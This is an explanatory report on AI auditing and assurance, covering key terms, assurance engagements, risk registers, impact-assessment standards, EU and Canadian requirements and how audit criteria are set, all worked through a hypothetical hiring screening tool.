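# Algorithm auditing and assurance: how organisations evaluate AI risk before deployment

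## What an AI audit is and who carries it out

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with the findings reported at the end. Organisations commission audits to catch faults before a system goes into use and to give outsiders reason to believe what they say about it. Some do so because a law requires it. In AI assurance, which overlaps with auditing, a practitioner weighs the evidence for a claim about a system and issues a conclusion that others can rely on. Both practices borrow mostly from financial auditing and product certification, with some methods from social scientists' experiments on discrimination.

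A hypothetical employer receives far more job applications than its recruiters can read. It is about to license a screening tool, trained on past hiring decisions, that scores and ranks applications so that recruiters can start with the highest-ranked. The software company that built the tool is the developer, and the employer that will use it is the deployer. The employer wants to know whether the highest-ranked applicants are good candidates and whether the ranking could lead to a discrimination case against it. The developer wants something it can show every customer without handing over its model. Applicants may not know the tool exists, but if they did, they would want to know whether it treats them fairly and what they can do if it does not. One document will rarely serve both the companies and the applicants. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), a post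 by a British government body, describes the same split more generally, between executives and developers, who need to demonstrate compliance, and affected people, who need to know enough to exercise their rights.

### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Question about the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it | How often does the tool rank a strong applicant low? |
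| Audit | A systematic examination against stated criteria, ending in reported findings | Does the tool meet the limit on group differences that the employer set? |
| Assurance | An evidence-based conclusion by a practitioner that lets others rely on a claim by the party responsible for a system | Can the employer believe the developer's statement that the tool meets that limit? |
| Impact assessment | A structured forecast, made before use, of whom a system may affect and how | Which applicants could the tool harm, and in what way? |
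| Certification | A third party's written statement that something meets specified requirements | Does the tool, or the developer's way of managing AI, meet a published standard? |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial | Is the body behind the certificate fit to issue it? |

This report's definitions of audit, certification and accreditation follow *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Conformity assessment is its umbrella term for any demonstration that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. The definition of assurance follows *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. The broad sense of evaluation comes from *Frontier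 AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

A data scientist who measures a tool's error rate has evaluated it. The measurement becomes part of an audit when someone compares it with a requirement set in advance and reports the result. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) distinguish audits from impact assessments by their output. An assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks, whereas an external audit has to reach an outcome that others can act on, such as pass or fail. Some audits lead to certification, and accreditation bodies vouch for the organisations that certify companies. UKAS, the British accreditation body, is developing accreditation for certification to ISO/IEC 42001,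 a standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles and processes by which an organisation governs its AI).

Many people in the field do not keep to these meanings. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that writers use auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. CDEI classes impact assessments and bias audits as "risk assurance", an open-ended inquiry into how a system works, and certification as "compliance assurance". The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses "assurance" more broadly, for any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, including when developers do this for their own products. Accountants are stricter about these terms, and IAASB warns practitioners against using "assurance", "audit" and "review" inappropriately in reports on other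 kinds of work.

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), by contrast, define an audit as an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment and in a punitive spirit. They define assurance as constructive work on both outcomes and processes throughout a system's life, and they treat auditing as one part of it. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

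The scheme fits poorly with the standards. ISO/IEC lists management systems and processes among the things an auditor may examine. IAASB treats consulting as a separate service from assurance, so continuous work with a client to reduce risks looks closer to consulting. The scheme would also make an audit before launch the exception, although that is when the employer most wants one. A buyer who hears that a product "has passed an audit" learns little until the seller explains what the auditor examined, against which criteria, and who controlled the work.

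### The parts of an assurance engagement

Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, argues that ISAE 3000 already supplies the structure AI assurance needs. Brown works at BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, and Lam and colleagues worked there when they wrote their framework, so the case for adopting the accountants' model comes largely from one company. ISAE 3000 still offers the most exact structure available.

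An engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, the practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the conclusion. IAASB allows the responsible party to be one of the users but not the only one. For a claim about how the screening tool ranks people, the developer is the responsible party and the employer is the main user. If the claim is about how the employer handles the rankings, the employer becomes the responsible party, and the users must include someone else, such as a regulator. Any of these parties, or an outsider, may commission the engagement.

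The subject matter is what the practitioner examines, which here is the tool's rankings over a defined set of applications. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging it. Brown gives "the system is fair" as an example of a claim that nobody can audit. A practitioner can check a claim about the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's. For example, the developer could claim that when the tool shortlisted candidates from last year's applications, the impact ratio was at least 80% for every ethnic group.

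Most properties of AI systems have no agreed standard to be judged against. Respondents to a US government consultation disagreed over whether independent audits are possible before criteria are agreed, according to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024). Some also warned of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to misrepresent its system.

The practitioner needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and IAASB cautions that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Evidence the practitioner obtains directly usually counts for more than evidence from inquiry, so recalculating the shortlisting rates is better than asking the developer's staff whether they calculated them. The practitioner then sets out the conclusion in a written report.

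An AI audit can be arranged in two ways, depending on who measures the system. In an attestation engagement, the developer or another party measures it and the practitioner checks the result; in a direct engagement, the practitioner measures it. Lam and colleagues prefer a version of the attestation model because they argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be unable to judge their own rigour objectively. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Their preference also assumes that the developer can test competently, which a small vendor of hiring software may not be able to do.

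### Limited and reasonable assurance

Practitioners offer two levels of confidence. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states an opinion. The IAASB's model wording is "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts more risk. The practitioner then refers to the procedures performed and states that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the entity failed to comply.

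For the screening tool, the positive form would be an opinion that the developer has fairly stated its shortlisting rates. The negative form would mean only that the practitioner found no reason to doubt them in the places checked. An error large enough to change the employer's decision is material at both levels, but a practitioner doing a limited engagement is more likely to miss it. How much more likely depends on the work done, because limited assurance ranges from a level that raises users' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount to one just below reasonable assurance. A careful reader of a limited report therefore starts with the summary of procedures. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because practitioners test selectively and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

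Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and could rule out material deception by the company at the highest. The upper two levels were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

### First, second and third parties

People also classify audits by the auditor's relation to what is being audited, but they use the same terms in conflicting ways. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, the first party is the organisation that provides the product or is itself being assessed, the second party has a user's interest in that product or organisation, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The employer is doing second-party work if it tests the screening tool on its own old applications before buying it. A consultant who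 carries out an internal audit under the developer's control is still doing first-party work.

Bogen reports a different convention, common in research on AI audits, in which "second party" means a reviewer under contract to the organisation being audited. If a developer pays an independent firm to audit the tool, a standards body could therefore class the firm as a third party and an academic could class it as a second party. Kim and colleagues use a broader definition than either, in which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include a colleague from another department. A vendor whose website mentions an "independent third-party audit" may be using any of these definitions.

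### Who sells what

Accountancy firms sell assurance reports, and the largest took part in early audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to undergo independent audits at the level of reasonable assurance. Brown says these firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a risk management process, but that the field as a whole was not ready to assess how the algorithms behaved. Brown competes with them but blames missing criteria, not the firms. IAASB (2026) has amended its requirements for accountants who use outside experts' work. The changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

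Certification bodies mainly sell certificates that an organisation's management system meets a standard. Such a certificate would show that the screening tool's developer governs its AI work in an orderly way, but not how the tool ranks people. Some certification bodies now offer testing too. BSI, the British standards organisation, has a service that checks algorithms, models and datasets.

Specialist AI auditors, such as BABL AI and ORCAA, are paid to examine particular systems, often for bias and often in hiring. Testing companies run a system, record what it does and sell the results, usually leaving someone else to decide whether the results are good enough. Brown describes assurance as a separate layer above this testing, in which a practitioner judges the evidence and gives an opinion. In practice, a specialist firm may do both testing and assurance.

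Non-profit evaluators focus on frontier models. METR, the best known, has worked with leading developers to design and run tests of their models but, as Bogen notes, it said in 2024 that nobody should mistake this work for meaningful oversight. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed.

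Internal audit teams work for the company they audit. In the common "three lines of defence" arrangement, the people who build a product manage its risks, a compliance or risk team oversees them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. Internal auditors can see more than almost any outsider, but management can ignore or suppress their findings.

The UK government estimated that Britain's AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. It called the quality of their services unclear and found that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications of competence in AI assurance. A consortium is now trying to build an AI assurance profession, with BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, leading on professional standing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*.

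### Where the practice came from

The earliest algorithm audits came from outside the companies concerned. Bogen traces many of today's tests to field experiments on housing discrimination, in which researchers checked whether housing providers refused people from protected groups or offered them different terms. In the hiring version that CDEI describes, experimenters submit two equally good CVs, one with a white British-sounding name and the other with a South Asian-sounding name. Academics and journalists applied this method to software. They fed in controlled inputs, compared the outputs and published the results, as in the Gender Shades study of facial analysis products. They needed no permission to do this, but they couldn't see how the systems worked internally.

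Companies then began auditing their own systems before release, as the US Federal Reserve had already asked banks to do with their financial models. Later, companies also paid outsiders to examine their systems. By 2021 ORCAA had audited the video-interview assessments of the hiring company HireVue, and academic researchers had examined its competitor pymetrics under a sponsored research grant. Legislators made some audits mandatory, notably in New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools and in the Digital Services Act. More requirements may follow. Brown reports that in April 2026 Virginia's legislature ordered a study of whether the state could set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI models.

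### The order of steps

An engagement for the screening tool would begin with the employer and developer working out whom the tool could harm, before they choose an auditor. Their answer shapes the later work, including the tests. For example, if recruiters seldom look beyond the first page of results, as in a case from Lam and colleagues, the test has to account for who reaches that page. The parties then agree on the scope and criteria and choose an auditor, who should decline an assurance engagement if the criteria are unsuitable or the evidence will be unavailable.

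Once engaged, the auditor uses questionnaires or interviews to learn how the tool works, and obtains documents and any system access needed for the audit's scope. In Lam and colleagues' procedure, the auditor forms a preliminary view from the documents and then verifies them, for instance by watching the developer's staff repeat a calculation. In a direct engagement, the auditor runs the tests instead. The developer may correct factual errors in the draft report before the auditor issues the final version, which includes a finding on each criterion and an overall opinion.

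The employer then decides whether to deploy the tool, with or without conditions, and may receive a certificate if the engagement provides for one. The findings apply to the version and period the auditor examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make parts of an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the employer returns to the risk assessment when the model is retrained or the rankings are put to a new use.

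## Assessing risks and impacts before testing

The risk assessment comes before any test of the screening tool, because nobody will measure how the tool treats applicants with career breaks unless someone has thought of them. An impact assessment covers effects on individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC (2025) explains in ISO/IEC 42005, its standard on AI impact assessment, that organisations can feed those effects into a wider risk assessment, which also covers risks to the organisations themselves, such as the cost of a lawsuit. The steps below appear in some form in most frameworks, including the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the model-risk guidance that US regulators give banks.

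### Listing and sorting the systems

The employer starts by listing the AI systems it uses or plans to use, including AI features built into other software. This can be hard. When Canada's government published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025, officials had to compile it from sources including old impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found plenty of information about what the systems could do, but little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff needed to run them. An entry that describes the screening tool only as "ranks applications" would have the same gap. It should also state who sees the ranking and what they may do with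 it.

The employer then sorts the list by stakes. It is usually enough to ask whether a system affects someone's job, money, health or rights, how many people it affects, and whether anyone can reverse a bad decision. The screening tool needs a full assessment, while software that books interview rooms needs only its line in the list. In the EU, the AI Act does some of this sorting by listing high-risk uses, including hiring. The European Commission released draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, as Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

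### Describing the use and the harm

A useful description of intended use is narrow enough that people can tell when someone departs from it. For example, it might say that the tool ranks applications for office jobs and that a recruiter reads every application before rejecting anyone. The team then lists the ways people are likely to depart from this. Busy recruiters may read only the first page of results. The employer may start using the tool for warehouse jobs, which the developer never trained it on. A manager may later use the scores to decide whom to make redundant.

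Next, the team identifies who the tool could harm. Applicants come first, including those who never learn that it exists. Recruiters are affected too, because they will have to defend rankings they can't explain.

The team then writes harm scenarios, each linking a cause to an event and an affected person. For example, a hiring tool has learned from past decisions to mark down applicants with career breaks, so it ranks a qualified applicant returning from parental leave on page nine of the results, and no recruiter opens the application. The team needs this detail because "bias" alone is too general for anyone to estimate its likelihood or design a test for it.

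### Rating the risks and filling in the register

The team rates each scenario for likelihood and severity. Many organisations use short scales and multiply the two levels. The employer might use these:

| Level | Likelihood in the first year | Severity: people wronged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 1% to below 10% | 2 to 9 |
| 3 | 10% to below 50% | 10 to 999 |
| 4 | 50% or more | 1,000 or more |

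A real severity scale would also consider how badly each person suffers and whether the employer can put it right. Before testing, the likelihoods are mostly guesses, so the team should write down where each one came from. A short register, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Risk | Harm scenario | Score before safeguards | Safeguard | Residual risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
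| A | A file fault makes 12 applications appear blank, and the tool ranks them last (11% likely) | 3 × 3 = 9 | The software sends blank files to a recruiter | 1 × 3 = 3, if a trial with faulty files succeeds | Recruitment manager |
| B | The tool marks down career breaks and ranks 9,000 applicants too low (9% likely) | 2 × 4 = 8 | The auditor tests for the effect, and the developer retrains the model if it appears | 2 × 4 = 8 until the test results arrive | Director of human resources |
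| C | Recruiters read only the first page, and 2,000 good applicants go unread (60% likely) | 4 × 4 = 16 | Recruiters also read a random sample of low-ranked applications | 3 × 4 = 12, because the sample reveals the problem but rescues few applicants | Chief executive |
| D | Applicants hide keywords in their CVs and displace five honest ones (30% likely) | 3 × 2 = 6 | The developer strips out hidden text | 2 × 2 = 4, if the filter works | Recruitment manager |

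The best safeguard is often to drop a use or change the design. Checks by staff are weaker and work only if staff look where the errors are. Without the random sample for risk C, the employer would see only the applicants whom the tool ranked highly and would never find good applicants whom it ranked low. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an employment insurance system describes a similar check, in which agents manually review randomly chosen claims where no change in benefits is expected.

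Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The register names a person who accepts it, and that person needs the authority to refuse. A project manager whose bonus depends on the launch date is a poor choice. Even after the risk is accepted in the register, releasing the tool requires a separate decision.

### Why multiplied scores can misrank risks

The register ranks risk A above risk B, with scores of 9 and 8. But the expected number of people wronged is 0.11 × 12, or about 1.3, for A, and 0.09 × 9,000, or 810, for B. An employer that addressed risks in order of score would fix A, the file fault, before B, even though B is expected to wrong more than 600 times as many people.

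The bands are part of the problem, since 12 people and 999 people get the same severity level, while likelihoods of 9% and 11% get different levels. Multiplying the levels makes this worse because they are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not a distance, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 2. If the employer had labelled its top severity band 5 instead of 4, risk B would have scored 10 and overtaken risk A, even though neither risk had changed.

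Adding the levels would make more sense if each step on both scales multiplied the underlying quantity by the same factor, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. With the bands above, adding the levels would still be a poor guide, because A and B would tie at 6 even though the figures being compared are 1.3 and 810.

Mantelero (2026) takes another approach in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a note for EU-funded researchers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that assessors rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. A good result on privacy therefore can't offset a bad one on discrimination. However, the employer must still judge which of two serious risks to tackle first.

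There is still a decent case for matrices. Teams rarely have figures as exact as 11% and 9,000, and filling in a rough grid requires them to judge both likelihood and severity, which many don't do. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed initial assessments of AI risk across critical infrastructure sectors and found that none combined the size of a harm with its probability, so even a crude matrix would have improved them. A grid also separates trivial risks from grave ones fairly well, and managers can read it quickly.

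The scoring method is unreliable for ranking risks with similar scores. The employer can reduce this problem by keeping the underlying estimates next to the scores, as the register does, and by sending every risk with severity 4 to a senior person, whatever its total score. The employer shouldn't rank risks by expected harm alone either, because that measure counts a person who loses an interview the same as a person who loses a career.

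### What ISO/IEC 42005 covers

ISO/IEC 42005, first published in May 2025, is the international standard for this kind of assessment. Half of it covers the process: when to assess, who is responsible, how to set impact scales and thresholds for sensitive or restricted uses, who approves the result, and when to review it. An employer could use the part on restricted uses to decide in advance never to use the tool's scores for redundancies.

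The other half concerns what to write down. The assessor describes the system's purpose, its intended and unintended uses, its data and models, and where and in which languages it will operate. They also identify the people it directly affects and other interested parties, then record its benefits, along with harms, possible failures, foreseeable misuse and the measures that address these problems. The annexes of BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025) include a sample template and a taxonomy of harms and benefits that covers fairness, safety, security and privacy, among other things.

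ISO (2025) presents the standard as guidance, and each organisation sets its own thresholds, so two employers could follow it carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same screening tool. An auditor can use the standard to check whether an assessment left something out, but needs other criteria to judge whether the tool is acceptable.

A fuller template seems to help. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) describes a form that researchers developed with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. Participants found its reports more complete than those from a baseline template, but this does not show that the form leads to better decisions.

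### What Article 27 of the EU AI Act adds

Article 27 legally requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they use a high-risk system, and to update it when the facts change. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

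Hiring tools count as high-risk under the Act, but most private employers fall outside Article 27. A city council that licensed the screening tool would have to do the assessment, while a supermarket chain could use the same tool on far more applicants without doing one.

The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
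- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

Much of this overlaps with ISO/IEC 42005. The main addition is that the deployer must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the deployer to get the regulator's approval.

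The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment applies from 2 December 2027. The European Commission published a draft template for the assessment on 16 November 2026 and opened it for comments until 15 January 2027, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the final version.

A private employer not covered by Article 27 may still need a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Europe's data protection authorities have also drafted a standard form for this assessment, the EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). The consultation on it ran until 9 June 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* (2026). An organisation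 that must do both assessments can build on the data protection assessment, because the rights assessment complements it where the two overlap, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The answers determine the system's impact level, which determines the safeguards the department needs. The government updated the tool and the directive that requires it on 24 June 2025. The version described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

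The risk questions are worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw risk score. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

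Suppose a department fills in the questionnaire for a screening tool and gets 90 risk points, which is 53%, or Level III. If the department also gets 62 mitigation points, just over the threshold, the score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the tool moves to Level II.

The table shows the main requirements proposed in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Departments should check the details against the directive as amended in 2025.

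| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | General account of the system | Also reasons to each person refused | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human role | Staff can override the system | Staff can override the system | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
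| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

In the example, the 15% deduction removes the requirements that a human make the final decision and that the department's most senior official approve the system. Departments first complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many answers about mitigation can only describe plans. They must complete it again before the system goes into use, which gives them a chance to catch plans that nobody carried out. The proposal did tighten approval at the lowest levels. The 2023 text of Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had no approval requirement for Levels I and II.

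Because the scoring adds all the answers together, a harmless answer in one area can also offset an alarming one in another. A system with the maximum score on every question about the decision and its impact, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, and be placed in Level II. A real system with such grave effects would probably score some points for its data and algorithm too.

The government also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but on risk questions a department that knows little about a product it has bought can get a lower level than one that has investigated. A safer rule for risk questions would be to choose the highest-scoring option until the department finds out the answer. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns more generally that scores like these can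 create risks when people misread them.

Critics have also complained that the form leaves little room to explain answers. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examined the completed assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews, and found yes-or-no answers with no space to elaborate. The 2025 update added space for explanations. But *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined a completed assessment with the same number of questions as the current form, and found that only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer.

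### Where assessments go wrong

Many of the worst problems come from assessing a system too late. Once an employer has signed a contract and announced the new system, the assessment can do little except suggest safeguards. Canadian departments have to consult their lawyers before they procure a system. Under the 2024 proposal, they would also keep the right to test proprietary software and bring in outside auditors. An employer can negotiate these rights before it buys the screening tool, but has much less leverage afterwards.

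*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports on 13 early, light-touch assessments of AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region between 2022 and 2026. The assessments cost little and found problems that developers could still fix. However, although the organisations showed goodwill, nothing rewarded them for acting on it.

Assessments can also fail by leaving out the people affected. Das and colleagues studied the assessment of a Canadian system that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers still make every refusal. The department consulted academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers, among others. It put the system at Level II and rated its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

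The researchers compared this with what applicants wrote on Reddit, where people described generic refusal letters and waits of many months. One applicant wanted their parents present for a birth and feared a second refusal. These posts don't show that the sorting system caused the delays or refusals. Reddit users are not representative of applicants, and few of them mentioned algorithms. But a system that decides which applications move faster can affect who waits, and applicants could have told the department how much waiting harms them.

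The Canadian scoring does little to make departments consult. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could score zero on it and still earn the 15% deduction with the other 67. In Europe, ENNHRI (2025), the network of national human rights institutions, asked the Commission to consult the public on the Article 27 template, and the Commission is now taking comments. The comments may improve the template, but Article 27 doesn't oblige a deployer to ask applicants about a particular tool.

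Teams also tend to write down safeguards without checking that they work, or even which risk they address. Of the 17 US assessments that GAO reviewed, seven partly addressed mitigation and ten did not address it, according to FedScoop's *DHS needs to beef up government's AI risk assessments, watchdog says*. These were first attempts covering whole sectors of the economy, so an assessment of a single product ought to do better. For the screening tool, the employer might list "a recruiter reviews every ranking" as a safeguard. It should not assume this reduces the risk until it has watched recruiters at work and seen how far down the list they read.

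Finally, an assessment achieves little if nobody can stop the project. In Canada, a deputy head or the Treasury Board can withhold approval from systems at the upper two levels. A private employer has to create that power itself. Before the assessment starts, the employer can name someone outside the project who can reject the tool, and write down which findings would lead to rejection.

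## Setting the scope and the criteria of an audit

The risk register lists what could go wrong with the screening tool, but an auditor can rarely examine everything on it. The parties therefore agree on a scope, meaning what the auditor will examine, and on the criteria. They should do this before anyone runs a test, because a developer that already knows the results can pick the version, customer and cut-off that make its tool look best.

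### Model, system or organisation

An audit of the model alone is usually the cheapest. The auditor gives the model a set of job applications and examines the scores. Another auditor can repeat the work, and the developer can show the result to every customer. But who gets an interview depends not only on the scores but also on where the employer sets a cut-off and how far down the list recruiters read.

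An audit of a whole hiring system examines how recruiters use the model as well as the model itself, so it comes closest to what the employer would have to defend if a rejected applicant sued. It costs more because someone has to watch recruiters at work. The findings also apply to only one employer, since another with the same model and more patient recruiters could get a different result.

An audit of the organisation looks at who is responsible for the tool, what they check before releasing a new version and how they handle complaints. It can give some evidence about future versions but, like a management-system certificate, little about how the current version ranks people.

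Developers that build a separate model for each customer can also have the process that produces the models audited. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes an audit of this kind at pymetrics in 2020. The company asks a client's best employees to play a set of games, then trains a model to find applicants who play like them. The auditors examined a blank template and the code from seven completed client projects. pymetrics had heavily modified the code for one of those clients, and the auditors limited their conclusions to the standard process.

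A sensible scope for an audit of the screening tool would cover the ranking as the employer's recruiters will see it and the developer's procedure for releasing new versions.

### Version, uses, groups and period

The scope should name the system's version and settings, because otherwise the auditor may test one configuration while the employer runs another. The criteria that Lam and colleagues published require a company to list every setting that users can change, identify those that affect outcomes and justify their default values.

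It is hard to decide which uses of a product to examine. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021) recommends examining enough of a vendor's models to represent the rest, for example through a random sample. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), ORCAA instead encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" use for its audit, because there is more to learn from hard cases. A hard case is useful for finding problems, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the whole product unless the auditor knows that the other uses are easier.

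Testing more demographic groups catches more problems but requires more data. The pymetrics auditors covered two gender groups and five racial or ethnic groups, and agreed in advance to leave out combinations such as Black men or Asian women. An audit without combinations can miss a tool that marks down Asian women but has acceptable results for women and for Asian applicants overall. New York City's law on hiring tools covers combinations. Religion and disability are harder to include because employers often don't collect data on them.

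Small groups are a problem too, because a few applicants can change the group's selection rate a lot. Lam and colleagues allow a company to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the sample if it justifies the exclusion and discloses the group's size and selection rate. But in a sample of 60,000 applications, a group could have almost 1,200 members and still fall below 2%. For a sample that large, a minimum number of people would be a better rule than a percentage.

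Data from a longer period cover more applicants, but some of them applied under conditions that no longer hold. Lam and colleagues ask for data from within a year of the analysis. For the screening tool, a full year would also include any seasonal graduate recruitment.

### Turning "the tool is fair" into criteria

ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, has five tests for whether criteria are suitable. "The tool is fair" fails all of them.

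| Test | What the criteria must do | Why "the tool is fair" fails |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Help the intended users make their decision | The employer can't tell which risk the claim addresses |
| Complete | Leave out nothing that could reasonably change that decision | The claim names no groups, uses or period |
| Reliable | Let different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | Two auditors could choose different measures and disagree |
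| Neutral | Be free from bias | The developer can choose a flattering meaning after seeing the results |
| Understandable | Make sense to the intended users | Applicants, lawyers and engineers mean different things by "fair" |

Suppose the employer plans to have recruiters read the top tenth of each ranking in full. The developer could then make this claim:

> Version 4.2 of the tool, on its default settings, met both of the employer's limits on group differences when tested on the 60,000 applications that the employer received for office jobs in 2025.

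The limits, which the employer set before the test, are:

- **Sex and ethnicity:** each group's rate of reaching the top tenth for a vacancy is at least 80% of the rate for the group that reaches it most often. The developer takes groups from the employer's diversity form, says how many applicants left it blank, and reports groups of fewer than 100 people without judging them.
- **Career breaks:** the developer takes 1,000 applications from the top tenth, adds a year of parental leave to each and changes nothing else. At least 980 stay in the top tenth.

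This version of the claim is relevant because it concerns the applications that recruiters will read. The second limit is included for completeness, since career breaks are in the risk register but not on the diversity form. Another auditor with the same data should get nearly the same figures, and a recruiter can understand them. The claim also avoids the word "fair", which would imply more than the two limits cover. The employer still needs separate criteria for whether the tool finds good candidates.

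Using the top tenth instead of a first page of 25 results also makes the claim more reliable. If women mostly applied for crowded vacancies, a smaller share of women than men would reach the first page even if the tool ranked everyone at random.

An audit's neutrality depends heavily on fixing the cut-off in advance, because a developer that chose it after seeing the results could pick one that its tool passes. Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the audit requires the women's selection rate to be at least 80% of the men's. If the top half of the ranking contains 530 men and 470 women, the women's rate at that cut-off is 89% of the men's and the tool passes. If the top tenth of the same ranking contains 125 men and 75 women, the figure there is 60% and the tool fails.

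Suitable criteria can still be too lenient. The auditor can check that the 80% limit is clear and measurable, but the employer has to decide whether a gap of up to a fifth is acceptable.

### Where published methods get their criteria

An early method took its criteria from a company's own principles, such as privacy and non-discrimination. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of whom worked at Google, designed it for internal audit teams to use before a product's launch. It has five stages:

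1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use, look at similar systems and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely touch the system itself.
2. **Mapping.** They work out who built what, interview the people involved and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing how a product could fail and what would follow.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather documents about the data and the model. If documents are missing, they may have the product team write them.
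4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures they have listed, then rate each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report, which can lead management to abandon the product.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with two fictional clients of a fictional consultancy. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The auditors find that the system works less well for under-represented groups, and suggest more varied training data and a smile trigger that customers have to switch on. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, and the audit might lead the consultancy to stall or cancel the project. These examples make the method easy to follow, but they can't show whether a real company would give up a paying client.

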